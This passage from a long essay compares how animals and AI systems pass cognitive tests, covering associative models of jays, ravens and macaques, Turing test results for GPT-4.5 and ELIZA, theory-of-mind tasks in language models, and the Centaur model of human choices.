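An animal that reasons about causes should conclude from the third stage that X caused the food in the second. X could then have caused it in the first stage too, without A, so the animal should respond less to A. Adjusting a link between A and B can't explain this change, because they have never appeared together. Animals showed this effect as well. But in 2001 Denniston and colleagues published an associative model, the extended comparator hypothesis, that can produce the same result. In their model, the response to a cue depends on a series of comparisons between its associations and those of other cues that have accompanied the reward.

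Many comparative psychologists think a workable associative explanation would show that the animals weren't reasoning about causes. Buckner disagrees, because an associative model may describe a cognitive process at a lower level. He asks whether the mechanism in the animal could also pass the other tests for cognition. If an associative system can produce the harder effect only by making such elaborate comparisons, and such a system is flexible in other ways too, then the model roughly describes how the animal reasons.

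He says much the same about a model of transitive inference, the ability to choose B over D in the table's example. Michael Frank and colleagues offered the model as an alternative to reasoning. But it works only because its network, which they based on the hippocampus, stores combinations of stimuli. An animal with such a network should be capable of many other kinds of flexibility.

On this view, researchers can test a prediction instead of arguing over whether to call a model "associative". If animals that show the harder form of backward blocking also reverse learned responses easily and apply what they have learned to new objects, that supports Buckner's interpretation. If they are rigid in everything else, the sceptics were right that the test showed less than it seemed to. More experiments on backward blocking alone can't distinguish between these possibilities.

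### Looser likenesses

Richardson and colleagues think Pylyshyn's standard is the wrong one for comparing brains with computers. A language model is unlikely to follow the same algorithm as a brain, and they see no need for it to. They propose a grade of equivalence between his and weak equivalence, under which two systems match to the extent that their work has the same seven features. (Confusingly, they call this middle grade "strong equivalence" and rename Pylyshyn's "hard equivalence".) The seven are:

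- generative trial and revision, which means making many attempts and revising them when they fail
- temporal extension, or returning to the same material on different occasions and building on earlier attempts
- engagement with uncertainty, which includes noticing that a problem is badly posed and holding off from a confident answer
- feedback with the medium, where a proof, a canvas or a set of data resists and changes the course of the work
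- value-laden framing, or judging which problems are worth working on
- social and dialogical accountability, which means having to answer other people's objections
- a formative dimension, in which the work changes the person who does it, as practice changes an apprentice

Richardson and colleagues treat these as aspects of one cycle of trying, meeting resistance and trying again. They find the cycle in a swarm of honeybees choosing a nest site, and even in slime mould, a single cell that builds efficient networks by reinforcing productive paths and pruning others. This standard is loose, because a mathematician and a slime mould can both meet it, at least in part.

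The proposed "process audits" would measure these features by scoring the whole course of a system's work as well as its answer. In one, the tester sets a problem that doesn't contain enough information to determine a single answer and sees whether the solver notices. In another, the tester disputes the solver's answer partway through to see whether it deals with the objection or gives in. In a third, the tester gives the solver the same or a related problem in a later session, without its notes, to see whether it has learned anything. People and machines can take the same audits, and a solver with a worse answer can get a better score.

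All of this is still behaviour, though more than an ordinary test would score. A system might produce false starts and second thoughts that play no part in reaching its answer, so Richardson and colleagues distinguish between carrying out a feature and only displaying it. Taking away the system's notes is one way to tell which it is doing. The researchers judged that all nine kinds of AI agent they considered carry out some trial and revision but only display temporal extension, because the agents read their earlier work back from files.

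This distinction is hard to apply evenly. A slime mould avoids places it has already explored by sensing the slime it left there, and Richardson and colleagues call this a form of memory stored in the environment. An agent's files are also memory stored in its environment, so either the slime mould also only displays the feature, or the agent deserves more credit. The features also fit months of research much better than recognising a face, which takes a moment and involves no drafts. A tester interested in brief acts of perception or memory would need a different list.

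Mckilliam, in *Do Mechanisms Matter for Inferences About Consciousness?*, gives a more general reason for caring about how a system works. A category that ignores mechanisms supports inferences only about what membership requires. Jet-skis and hot-air balloons are both things that could get him off a desert island, but he could study balloons for years and learn very little about jet-skis. Cowry shells, coins and computer records have all served as money. From that alone, we can expect them to last and to be hard to get without trading, since they would otherwise be useless as money, but we can't expect much else.

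Mckilliam writes about consciousness. In people, experience accompanies a group of abilities, such as combining information from different senses. A plausible explanation is that a distinct kind of processing in the brain produces all these abilities and also feels like something. When an animal or a machine has the same abilities, we can infer that it has the same kind of processing and is therefore probably conscious. But as far as anyone knows, the abilities don't require experience in the way that money requires durability. Mckilliam concludes that if we look inside and find a profoundly different mechanism, the behaviour is no longer evidence of experience. He compares this to learning that a car's fuel gauge has been stuck on empty for months. The tank may still be empty, but the gauge is no longer a reason to think so.

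Part of this argument is specific to consciousness and open to dispute. Mckilliam holds that we don't postulate experience in others to explain what they do, because a scientist who had no experiences could explain human behaviour without it. Palminteri and Wu think that we do postulate it for that purpose. The argument also applies only in part to abilities such as arithmetic, where something counts as having the ability if it can do certain things. We can expect anything that reliably adds twenty random ten-digit numbers to manage nineteen, however it works, but we can't assume that it will get tired or make the mistakes that children make.

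### How fine a description

Mckilliam has to say which differences are profound, and he uses mousetraps to explain what he means by a similar mechanism. For him, two systems have similar mechanisms if the same functional model describes both and its parts correspond to real parts of each. A snap trap has a trigger that detects the mouse and a sprung bar that detains it. Another trap he describes is a beer can covered in peanut butter and balanced on a stick over a bucket, so that the can spins when a mouse climbs on and the mouse falls in. This trap has no spring or bar, but it does have a detector and a detainer, so its mechanism is similar to the snap trap's. A glue trap's mechanism is not similar, because it has a detainer but arguably no detector.

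But someone who described all three traps as bait plus restraint would group them together, and someone who cared about springs would separate the snap trap from the bucket. Every proposal that requires the same process faces this problem, because any two systems differ if described in enough detail and match if described coarsely enough. If no level of detail is privileged, a tester can make two systems count as the same or different just by choosing how to describe them.

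If the description of the process is too fine, it excludes intelligent beings unlike us, such as Block's Martians. An even finer one excludes people who do long division differently from the tester. If the description is too coarse, such as "takes in information and uses it to choose a response", it readmits the lookup table and makes the class a mixture again. Buckner faces the same difficulty in looking for a mechanism that mammals, birds, octopuses and bees might share. He suggests that mathematical models of the hippocampus may have the right level of detail, and accepts that octopuses and insects may remain borderline cases, as mercury is among metals.

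Some researchers would stop asking whether animals have a capacity and ask only which of its component mechanisms they have. Boyle (2023), in *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science*, replies that agreeing on whether two species share a mechanism can be just as hard. She argues that whether two things are of the same kind depends on the scientific domain, meaning the collection of things and events that a science studies.

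She gives the example of the bears of the ABC Islands, off Alaska, which descend from both polar bears and brown bears. They can breed with either, but they are brown and adapted to their surroundings as brown bears are. A geneticist, who studies how traits pass through interbreeding populations, should count them as polar bears, while an ecologist, who studies animals' place in an ecosystem, should not.

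Boyle thinks many disputes about animal minds arise in this way. Rats will free a trapped cagemate, sometimes at a cost to themselves, and researchers disagree about whether this is empathy. Someone studying disorders of human empathy needs animals in which empathy has a similar biological basis, while someone studying how human empathy evolved needs species closely related to us. Someone studying why empathy evolves at all needs species that have faced similar pressures, however distantly related they are. These researchers may draw the boundary of empathy in different places, so whether rats have it depends on the purpose of the question.

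Our interests determine which domain we study, but which categories work there is a matter of fact. For Boyle, a category is a natural kind in a domain if it supports good predictions and explanations there, and does so better than any other category would. A tester can therefore get the grain wrong. Even in humans, a category may turn out to cover a mixture of processes. Psychologists have looked for insight in animals, meaning the sudden solution of a problem after an impasse, but it isn't clear that sudden solutions come from a single process in people either.

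### Whether cognition is one thing

Boyle leaves open whether cognition as a whole is a natural kind. The philosopher Colin Allen doubts that it has any single mark. According to Buckner, Allen holds that cognitive processes have only a family resemblance, meaning that they share various features but no one feature is common to them all. Buckner accepts the resemblance but adds that a shared mechanism may explain it. Allen has also argued that cognitive science can make progress without a definition of its subject.

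Facchin, in *Why can't we say what cognition is*, hopes that Allen is right about this, because he thinks nobody can currently supply a mark of cognition, meaning a set of conditions that all cognitive processes meet and nothing else does. Cognitive science has split into rival traditions, which treat cognition as the manipulation of symbols, as the activity of neural networks, as the behaviour of a dynamical system that may extend beyond the brain, or as a form of prediction. Each tradition implies a different mark. The traditions compete, so we can't combine them, and they are equally legitimate and all produce results, so we can't choose between them. Facchin also criticises philosophers who try to settle the matter by intuition, and gives jade as an example of how intuition can go wrong.

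Facchin's argument is a serious problem for anyone who wants a test for cognition in general. It also has some force against Buckner, who avoids strict conditions but takes his cluster from one branch of research and allows that other accounts may suit other debates. Most testers need something less ambitious. For example, they can investigate whether passing the Sally-Anne task predicts how a system will handle other people's beliefs without first deciding whether plants and bacteria think.

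### Choosing the grain by prediction

If a test is meant to predict what a system will do in other situations, the tester can also use prediction to decide how finely to describe the process. The tester groups the systems according to each rival description and gives some members of each group a new task. The best description is the one for which those members' results most accurately predict how the rest of their group will do on the task.

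In a group of 100 multiplying systems like those described earlier, thirty might use long multiplication, thirty repeated doubling and forty a table that stops at 99 × 99. Only the systems that use a table would fail the new task, 137 × 24. We can measure the error of each prediction by scoring success as 1 and failure as 0, then squaring the difference between that score and the predicted chance of success.

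| How the tester groups the systems | Predicted chance of success | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| All together | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Calculators, tables | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Long multipliers, doublers, tables | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |

Separating the calculators from the tables removes all the error, so separating the two methods of calculation as well improves nothing. It also leaves a tester able to predict less. A tester who has seen only long multipliers and tables attempt the new task can use the second grouping to predict how the doublers will do, but under the third has no evidence about them. The second grouping therefore has the right level of detail for this purpose. The third would probably be better for predicting which mistakes each system will make when it is overloaded, as Boyle's view would lead us to expect.

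Mckilliam suggests a similar way of deciding whether neural details matter for consciousness, which is to ask whether a cognitive model or a neural one better explains why the abilities that accompany experience occur together. He notes, however, that the number of abilities a model explains may depend on how fine-grained the model is. New tasks provide some protection against this, because a description that merely fits the details of old cases will do badly on them. But new tasks can only check predictions about what a system does, since nobody can observe whether it has experiences.

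For other abilities, the main obstacle is a shortage of data. The comparison requires many systems that have all been given the same range of tests, but Buckner found that most research groups specialise in only one or two kinds of test, because each new experimental method takes so much work to master.

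## Do simple processes pass the tests used on animals?

Nobody could build Block's lookup table, and Shieber calculated that even one the size of the universe would fail a conversation of a few minutes. But most animal tests are much narrower than a conversation. An animal may only have to choose one of five objects or one of three responses, and a process that fits easily inside a small brain might pass such a test. Critics of animal research have proposed such processes, and some have built one and put it through the test.

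When a simple process passes a test, people draw three conclusions that are easy to confuse. The weakest is that a simple process could produce the result. A stronger one is that this process does produce it in the animals, which requires evidence about the animals themselves. Some people also conclude that the test is worthless, which is true only if a pass provides no evidence about any capacity we care about.

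### Pigeons at a mirror

In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup reported that chimpanzees passed the mirror test, and took this as evidence that they had a concept of themselves. In 1981 Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner trained three pigeons to pass a version of it. They rewarded the birds for pecking blue dots stuck to parts of their bodies that they could see. Separately, they taught the birds to use a mirror to find where a dot had just appeared. They then stuck a dot on each pigeon's breast and fitted a bib so that the bird could see the dot only in the mirror. The pigeons pecked towards the dots on their own breasts. Epstein and colleagues argued that the training explained this without any self-concept.

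Gallup replied that training one species step by step to copy another's behaviour doesn't show that the other species came to behave that way for the same reason. *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* (2020), which quotes his reply, concedes the point but adds that there is almost no evidence that pigeons solve complex tasks differently from monkeys. It recommends comparing the detailed pattern of each species' performance as well as whether it succeeds.

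Gallup's objection is a good one, because nobody had trained his chimpanzees to touch marks. The experimenters built the pigeons' behaviour from components, so we know where it came from, but that is weak evidence about animals without the same training. The study does show that a pass means little if the animal has practised the components. It would be harder to explain a trained pigeon that went on to use the mirror to examine parts of its body where it had never found a dot.

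### Jays that move their food

Scrub jays bury food for later and steal from one another. Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton let jays hide worms in ice-cube trays, either in private or in view of another jay. Hours later, each bird got its tray back when it was alone. It dug up some of the worms and hid them again, moving a larger share if another jay had watched it hide them the first time.

Perhaps the jay works out that the other bird saw the worms, knows where they are and intends to steal them. Sceptics think it has merely learned rules such as "hide food far from other birds", but they have had to propose a new rule for almost every new finding. To avoid this, van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012), in *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’*, simulated a bird that moves its food because of stress and faulty memory. Its memory follows a standard model of human memory, in which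 recent and repeated events leave stronger traces. The simulated bird behaves as follows:

1. A watching bird causes it stress, so it sometimes digs up a worm it has just hidden and hides it somewhere else.
2. When the tray comes back, it remembers hiding worms in more places than now contain one.
3. It searches some of the empty places, and each failure adds to its stress.
4. When it finds a worm, it moves it if failures make up more than 0.6 of its remembered searches in that tray, with stronger memories counting for more.

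By the last step, the simulated bird has no memory of whether another bird watched it. Yet the simulated birds, like the real ones, moved more worms after being watched, more after a dominant bird had watched than a subordinate one, and more from the tray nearer the watcher. The effect of distance came from the only rule van der Vaart and colleagues assumed the birds had already learned, to hide food far from others. This rule left fewer worms in the near tray, so the bird failed more often there.

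The modellers adjusted several settings to match the real birds, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would have been. They said themselves that it did not show that jays can't reason about other minds. But they also made four predictions that could prove their model wrong:

- Birds that move more food later will also have moved more while first hiding it.
- When they get the tray back, birds will start moving food only after several failed searches.
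- They will move a larger share from emptier trays, even if an experimenter decided how much went into each.
- Any source of stress will make them move more food, whether or not another bird is involved.

Thom and Clayton (2013), in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, tested the prediction about stress on eight jays. The birds hid an average of about 14 peanuts each, and the researchers secretly removed them all. Later the birds received 40 more peanuts, a new tray, and either the robbed tray or one that had never contained any nuts. They evidently noticed the theft, because they put a smaller share of their peanuts in the robbed tray than in the always-empty one. But they hid no more peanuts overall when given the robbed tray (*p* = 0.73), although in the model the same drive leads birds to hide new food and move old food.

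Their other experiment is probably stronger evidence against the model. Each jay hid marked peanut halves in a single tray, some while another jay watched and some in private. In the model, failed searches make a bird distrust a whole tray, so the jays should have moved equal shares of both sets. Instead, they took out a larger share of the peanuts they had hidden while being watched.

Neither result is final. Thom and Clayton assumed that theft was stressful without measuring stress, and did not count how often the birds moved the same nut while first hiding it. Van der Vaart and colleagues had also suggested that a jay might associate stress with particular hiding places when it sees the earlier watcher again. No watcher was present when Thom and Clayton's birds moved their nuts, so something else, such as the hiding place, would have had to make them stressed again.

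The published stress model is therefore probably not how jays do it, but that doesn't establish that they read minds. A jay that had learned to move food after being watched would also pick out the right nuts. Supporters of the mind-reading explanation point out that only jays that have stolen food move their own food. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (2025) still interprets this as the birds using their experience as thieves. Van der Vaart and colleagues suggested a more mundane explanation, that only thieves have learned that trays can move from one cage to another, so only they feel threatened by a neighbour.

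### Apes and ravens that save a tool

Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call taught orangutans and bonobos to use a tube or a hook to get a reward from a device. They then blocked access to the device and offered each ape the right tool and three useless objects. The ape had to leave the room for an hour, or for 14 hours in one test, and could use the tool later only if the ape had chosen it before leaving. Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath gave ravens similar tests, in which the useful object was either a stone that worked a device or a bottle cap that the ravens could trade with a person for food. In some trials, the objects included a small piece of food. The apes and the ravens chose the useful object more often than expected by chance, and both pairs of researchers concluded that the animals were planning.

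Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated both studies with a model that stores two kinds of value. One, *v*, is the value of performing a certain behaviour in response to a stimulus. The other, *w*, is the value that a stimulus has acquired by leading to something good, as a click does for an animal that always gets food after hearing one. When a behaviour takes the animal from one stimulus to the next, the values change by

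Δ*v* = *α*(*u*′ + *w*′ − *v*)

Δ*w* = *α*(*u*′ + *w*′ − *w*)

Here *u*′ is the inborn value of the next stimulus, *w*′ is its acquired value and *α* is the speed of learning.

Lind set *α* at 0.2 and the value of the good food at 6. Each time the simulated raven trades a bottle cap for food, the acquired value of the person rises, first to 1.2, then 2.16, then 2.93, approaching 6. Picking up the cap leads to the person, so that action gains value too. After the 35 training trials its value is about 5.98, ignoring the small penalty Lind gave each action. The small piece of food has a value of only 2. Lind made the chance of each choice proportional to *e*^*v*, so the bird is more than fifty times as likely to take the cap as the food. It seems to be restraining itself for the sake of a future trade, although it can't imagine the trade.

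The simulated animals also chose the useful objects more often than chance. As in the real studies, the ravens did better than the apes, which had received less training, but the simulated ravens did worse with the stone than the real ones. The simulation matched the real results least well in a control test where apes got a reward for bringing back the tool without having to use it. Mulcahy and Call had included this test to rule out conditioning, and their two new apes brought back the right tool only 2 times in 16. Lind answers that the connection between tool and reward was less clear in this test. This explanation is plausible but needs its own experiment.

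Lind also ran a version with *v* but not *w*. This was a stimulus-response system, which links present inputs directly to responses without representing goals or outcomes. It never learned to prefer the useful objects, and it took the small piece of food. Passing the tests therefore rules out at least this process.

Osvath and Kabadayi had already answered other critics by defining flexible planning as making decisions about futures that the animal can't currently perceive, in areas for which it has no predisposition. Lind points out that his simulated animals meet this definition. For disputes like this, Boyle recommends banning the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement remains. Without the word "planning", the two sides would still disagree about whether a raven picking up a cap represents the coming trade or is just attracted to the cap, and an experiment could help to answer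 that question.

Young children may pass some of these tests just by choosing an object that attracts them. In a 2018 study by Dickerson, Ainge and Seed, children saw a problem and then chose between two objects. Both objects had acquired a high value, but only one would solve the problem. Children under five chose at random, although they could remember the problem.

Researchers from both sides of the dispute then designed a similar test for crows and registered their plan in advance. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, showed each crow a device containing food. Five minutes later, in another compartment, they offered it a stick, a stone, a hook, a ball and a piece of apple. Ten minutes after that, it could return to the device. The crows learned this routine with a device that needed the stick. The researchers then tested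 them with one that needed the stone and another that needed the hook, both of which the crows already knew how to use.

A crow that chose the object with the highest value should have taken the stick, which had recently earned it the most food. Nine crows began training, and the four that reached the test chose correctly 9, 7, 7 and 3 times out of 10, where guessing would give 2. A fixed value for each object can't explain the three high scores. But a crow might remember the device it saw and take the tool it associates with that device, without thinking about the future. Boeckle and colleagues considered an associative explanation unlikely but could not rule it out. Because they tested crows, their results are weak evidence of how the ravens and apes had passed the earlier tests.

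### Monkeys that skip hard questions

Metacognition is the ability to monitor one's own thinking, for example by noticing that one isn't sure. In a common test, a monkey sees a box of dots on a screen and has to classify it as sparse or dense. A correct answer earns food and a wrong one brings a delay. The monkey can also make an "uncertain" response, which earns nothing and moves on to the next box. Macaques use it mostly for boxes near the borderline. People do the same and say they felt unsure.

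Reinforcement could also explain why the monkey skips hard trials. It makes most of its mistakes near the borderline, so answering there becomes less attractive and it skips instead. To rule this out, Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, gave feedback only after whole blocks of trials, so that a monkey couldn't tell which answers had earned the food. The monkeys still skipped the hardest trials. But Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, showed that a simple model of reinforcement learning could reproduce the main findings even with delayed feedback, along with several others that researchers had thought such models couldn't reproduce.

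In *Formal models in animal-metacognition research*, Smith, Zakrzewski and Church (2015) replied that a good fit proves very little. They fitted two models, each with two adjustable settings, to about 3,000 trials by one macaque. In the associative model, the attraction of answering "sparse" or "dense" falls towards the borderline, while the attraction of skipping stays constant. In the metacognitive model, the animal skips whenever its impression of the box falls between two confidence limits. Across 180 response rates, the associative model was off by 0.019 on average and the metacognitive one by 0.014. When Smith and colleagues fitted the metacognitive model to the output of the associative one, the average difference was only 0.0013, so any data that fitted one model would fit the other almost as well.

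This is a strong reason not to choose between those two models by their fit. Smith and colleagues used their own associative model, so this doesn't show that Le Pelley's model is interchangeable with a metacognitive one. It also doesn't undermine Le Pelley's narrower point that delayed feedback alone does not rule out reinforcement learning.

A 2013 experiment by Smith and others distinguished better between the accounts. They gave macaques a second, simultaneous task that took up working memory. It disrupted skipping far more than the "sparse" and "dense" responses. If all three were learned reactions to the dots, the extra task should have affected them similarly. Smith and colleagues concluded that skipping depends on a different kind of processing, but not that the monkeys were conscious of their doubts. A monkey might also need working memory to assess how risky an answer is, without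 representing its own uncertainty.

Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, report a consensus that simple associative learning can't fully explain what primates do in these tests, but add that no single type of test is free from rival explanations. People may also rely on external cues when they judge how sure they are, so a test that disqualified any animal for using such cues might disqualify people too.

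### Whether to prefer the simpler explanation

In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan advised researchers not to explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do. Under this rule, now called Morgan's canon, researchers would choose an explanation based on association over one based on a higher faculty whenever both fit equally well.

The rule is a useful check on people's readiness to see minds everywhere, including in the chatbot ELIZA. Simple models are also practical, as Lind emphasises, because researchers can run them as programs and find out where they fail. The stress model of jays was useful for this reason even though it was probably wrong.

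Simplicity is hard to measure, though, because an account can be simple in one way and not in another. It may have few parts, its parts may be basic, or it may cover many results at once. Smith and colleagues complain that when an experiment rules out one associative cue, critics propose another, whereas a single ability to monitor uncertainty would explain performance in many tasks. They add that people's and monkeys' results look nearly identical when graphed and that the two species share an ancestry, so it is simpler to explain both sets of results in the same way.

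Mikhalevich, Powell and Logan (2017), in *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?*, argue against always preferring simpler explanations. They would also consider a species' evolution and way of life. If distantly related animals that face similar problems have evolved similar abilities, that is some reason to expect the same ability in another species that faces those problems.

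A better reason for taking association seriously is that most animals are known to learn by it. A researcher can therefore give it a high probability before seeing the results, just as a doctor suspects a common illness before a rare one. Evidence can then change that probability. The high starting probability applies only to the kinds of association that the species is known to be capable of, not to every model labelled "associative".

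### Why flexibility doesn't identify a mechanism

Researchers often treat flexible behaviour as the best evidence of complex thought. Mikhalevich and colleagues call behaviour flexible if experience can change its governing rules throughout an animal's life. A male fruit fly's courtship isn't flexible in this sense, because he begins the same sequence whenever he detects the right scent from a female.

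Lind's simulated raven is flexible by this standard. If the bottle cap stopped earning food, the cap's value would fall and the bird would eventually leave it alone. A bird that could imagine the trade would change its behaviour too, perhaps sooner. Flexible behaviour therefore rules out a fixed reflex, but many kinds of learning and reasoning could produce it. Mikhalevich and colleagues add that some definitions worsen the problem by equating cognition with whatever produces flexible behaviour. Under such a definition, flexible behaviour can't also be evidence for a particular cognitive mechanism.

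Buckner hoped to make more progress by looking for several kinds of flexibility at once. But modellers can extend an associative account after each new result, as they did with backward blocking, and supporters of a richer account can be just as vague about which results would count against it. Both sides therefore need to commit to their predictions before the experiment.

### Predictions that differ

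In the earlier calculation, the tester needed a second test to tell processes A and B apart, one that A usually passed and B usually failed. Researchers need a similar test for the crows, where a crow that associates each tool with a device should choose differently from one that anticipates using the tool.

Boeckle and colleagues suggest a test that might work. The experimenter would show a crow a device, remove or destroy it while the crow watches, and then offer the tools and the apple. The crow should still take the tool if it picks whichever one goes with the device it saw, but should take the apple if it is preparing to use the tool. The test would need the same crows that passed the original one, since other crows might have learned to solve that one in a different way.

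*Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* (2024) describes an experiment of this kind. The monkeys could look for hidden food before choosing where to reach, and the researchers varied how much effort looking required. If the monkeys looked because of learned cues, extra effort should have had no effect, or the same effect whether or not they already knew where the food was. If they kept track of what they knew, extra effort should have made them skip looking only when they already knew. Of nine monkeys that had otherwise seemed metacognitive, five showed this second pattern, and it was statistically significant in three. The researchers may have had too few trials to detect it in the others. Monkeys of the same species may also solve the task by different processes, in which case one macaque's success would not reliably predict how another will behave.

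## Do AI systems pass tests in the way people do?

A language model's training text may include the test, the answers and long discussions of both, which gives it a way to pass that nonhuman animals don't have. Language models also learn from what people have written, so they may give the answers people give without reaching them in the same way.

### ELIZA and the five-minute test

The chatbot ELIZA had no training text. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published it in 1966, and in its best-known script it plays a therapist who turns the patient's remarks into questions. It handles each remark as follows:

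1. It looks for words on a list of keywords and picks the one with the highest rank.
2. It compares the remark with the patterns stored for that keyword. One pattern is "you", followed by any words, followed by "me".
3. It puts the words from the middle of the remark into a ready-made reply. "It seems that you hate me" becomes "What makes you think I hate you?"
4. If it finds no keyword, it says something like "Please go on" or returns to an earlier remark that contained "my".

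Each pattern has several replies, which ELIZA uses in turn. The program has no information about hatred, or about anything else the patient mentions.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In each game, a judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The machines were three language models and ELIZA, which the researchers included to check that judges could recognise a weak machine. Some language models played with a minimal prompt, which told them to convince the judge that they were human. Others also had a persona prompt, which described a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, leaves out full stops, mostly answers in fewer than five words and doesn't pretend to know much.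 The researchers delayed the language models' messages to imitate reading, thinking and typing.

The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the person, over 1,023 games.

| Machine | All judges | Prolific | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 76% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 65% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1, minimal prompt | 38% | 47% | 26% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 36% | 42% | 28% |
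| ELIZA | 23% | 27% | 18% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 21% | 25% | 17% |

If judges can't tell a machine from a person, they should pick the machine as the human about 50% of the time. Judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona more often than they picked the real person.

ELIZA scored about the same as GPT-4o, a language model that could write essays and computer programs. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports a similar result from an earlier online test, in which ELIZA passed in 22% of games and GPT-3.5 in 20%. These scores would have been a very poor guide to what else the systems could do. GPT-4.5's two scores are a poor guide too, because the prompt doubled its success rate but only told it how to behave.

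The judges' conversations help to explain this. In 61% of games they made small talk, and in half they asked about things like feelings, opinions and experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often explained their verdicts by the witness's style, such as a typing error, or by how smoothly the conversation went. Judges were most accurate when they said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they found it sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI.

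The philosophers Daniel Dennett and James Moor trusted the Turing test because a judge can ask about anything and follow up on the answers. The judges who tested GPT-4.5 had that freedom but seldom used it to test the witnesses severely, and a typical game had only eight messages. GPT-4.5's pass therefore shows that it could imitate casual conversation, but the pass is weak evidence of the thousands of other abilities that Dennett expected it to reveal. GPT-4.5 had many of those abilities anyway, and its prompt told it to hide some of them, much as Turing's imagined machine would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

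Jones and Bergen call the test a measure of humanlikeness rather than a direct test of intelligence. They argue that stylistic tricks could not explain the whole result, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person in every game it won. That seems right, since a trick like leaving out full stops wouldn't have helped ELIZA answer a question about its weekend. But a machine can outperform ELIZA without working the way people do.

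### Where Sally looks, and what is in the bag

The Sally-Anne task, in which Anne moves Sally's sandwich while Sally is out, is one of two common tests of whether someone understands false beliefs. The other uses a container with a misleading label, such as a closed bag that says "chocolate" but contains popcorn. A character finds the bag, and the tester asks what she believes is inside. To answer "chocolate", a child has to set aside their own knowledge that the bag contains popcorn.

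The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave both kinds of task to eleven language models. Hu and colleagues report that GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-old children. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models by itself or the tasks don't measure it in people. The engineer with the mirror-test robot offered the same choice. Both left out the possibility that a test works for children but not for machines that can pass it in some other way.

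In 2023, Tomer Ullman, one of Hu's co-authors, had made small changes to the stories to check whether models were passing the tests in another way. In one version the bag was transparent, so the character could see the popcorn inside. GPT-3.5 still answered that she would believe it held chocolate. Other researchers found similar failures. But later studies found that GPT-4 did as well as people on tests of understanding hints and misdirection, and better than people on puzzles with six layers of belief (what one person thinks another thinks a third thinks, and so on).

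Hu and colleagues explain the disagreement by distinguishing two things a tester might want from a model: behaviour matching, which means giving the answers people give, and computation matching, which means working out those answers in the way people do. They think most researchers who credited models with theory of mind were looking for behaviour matching, while those who denied it used altered stories to look for computation matching. If so, both groups could be right.

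This explains only part of the dispute. Nearly everyone would say that the character can see the popcorn, so a model that answers "chocolate" differs from people in its behaviour as well as its computations. The two camps also used different stories. One tested the model on the standard stories, where it agreed with people, and the other tested it on variants, where it didn't. Anyone testing whether a model's behaviour matches people's has to decide which stories the match should cover, and few people would be satisfied if it covered only textbook examples.

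Computation matching is hard to establish because psychologists don't agree on what computation people use to infer what others think and want. People may have a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and use it to reason backwards from an action. They may imagine themselves in the other person's place. Or they may infer someone's mental state directly from visible cues, such as the direction of her gaze. A model could match one of these computations and not the others.

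Altered stories can also test more than theory of mind. To answer the transparent-bag question correctly, a system has to notice an unusual detail in an otherwise familiar story and infer what it implies. Hu and colleagues warn that hard variants may become tests of general reasoning. A model might fail because it missed the word "transparent", even if it can reason about beliefs. The tester could check by asking whether the character can see into the bag. If the model answers yes but still gives "chocolate" as its answer to the original question, it is failing to connect what she sees with what she believes.

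### Questions the model has met before

The Sally-Anne task dates from 1985, and many textbooks, articles and websites describe it. A model's training data may therefore contain the story and its answer many times. A version with different names and objects still poses the same problem.

A company can keep updating a model with the latest test questions, a practice Hu and colleagues call "training away". The model then seems more sophisticated, although its underlying computations are the same. If a model that once failed Ullman's transparent-bag story now passes, it may have become better at reasoning about what people can see, or it may have been trained on discussions of the story. We can't tell which from its answer to that story, but testing it on an unpublished one might show us.

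People can practise for tests too, but examiners know roughly how practice affects their results. A child may have heard the Sally-Anne story before, but will not have read everything psychologists have written about it. Konigsberg explains more generally why the same answer can be better evidence in a person. When someone says they are in pain, we also know that they have a nervous system, a body that can be injured and a childhood in which they learned what pain is. These facts would support the conclusion that they are in pain even if their words were misleading. We lack most of this supporting evidence for a machine, so we have to rely more on its words. This is a good reason to test machines more widely than people, but not to ignore the results.

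### A model of ten million choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, tried to match human behaviour on a much larger scale than theory-of-mind tests, which use a few stories. They collected 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made more than ten million choices. They wrote out each participant's session as text, starting with the instructions and then recording what the person saw, chose and received on each trial. They used this text to train Llama 3.1, an existing language model, to predict the choices. The adjustable settings they added amounted to only 0.15% of the original model's size.

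Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored each prediction as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability Centaur gave to the choice the person made, so a lower score is better. Centaur's average score was 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of 64%. The specialised models psychologists had designed for particular experiments averaged 0.56, or 57%, and Centaur beat them in all but one experiment. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data.

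| What was new | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The structure (three options instead of two) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The subject (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

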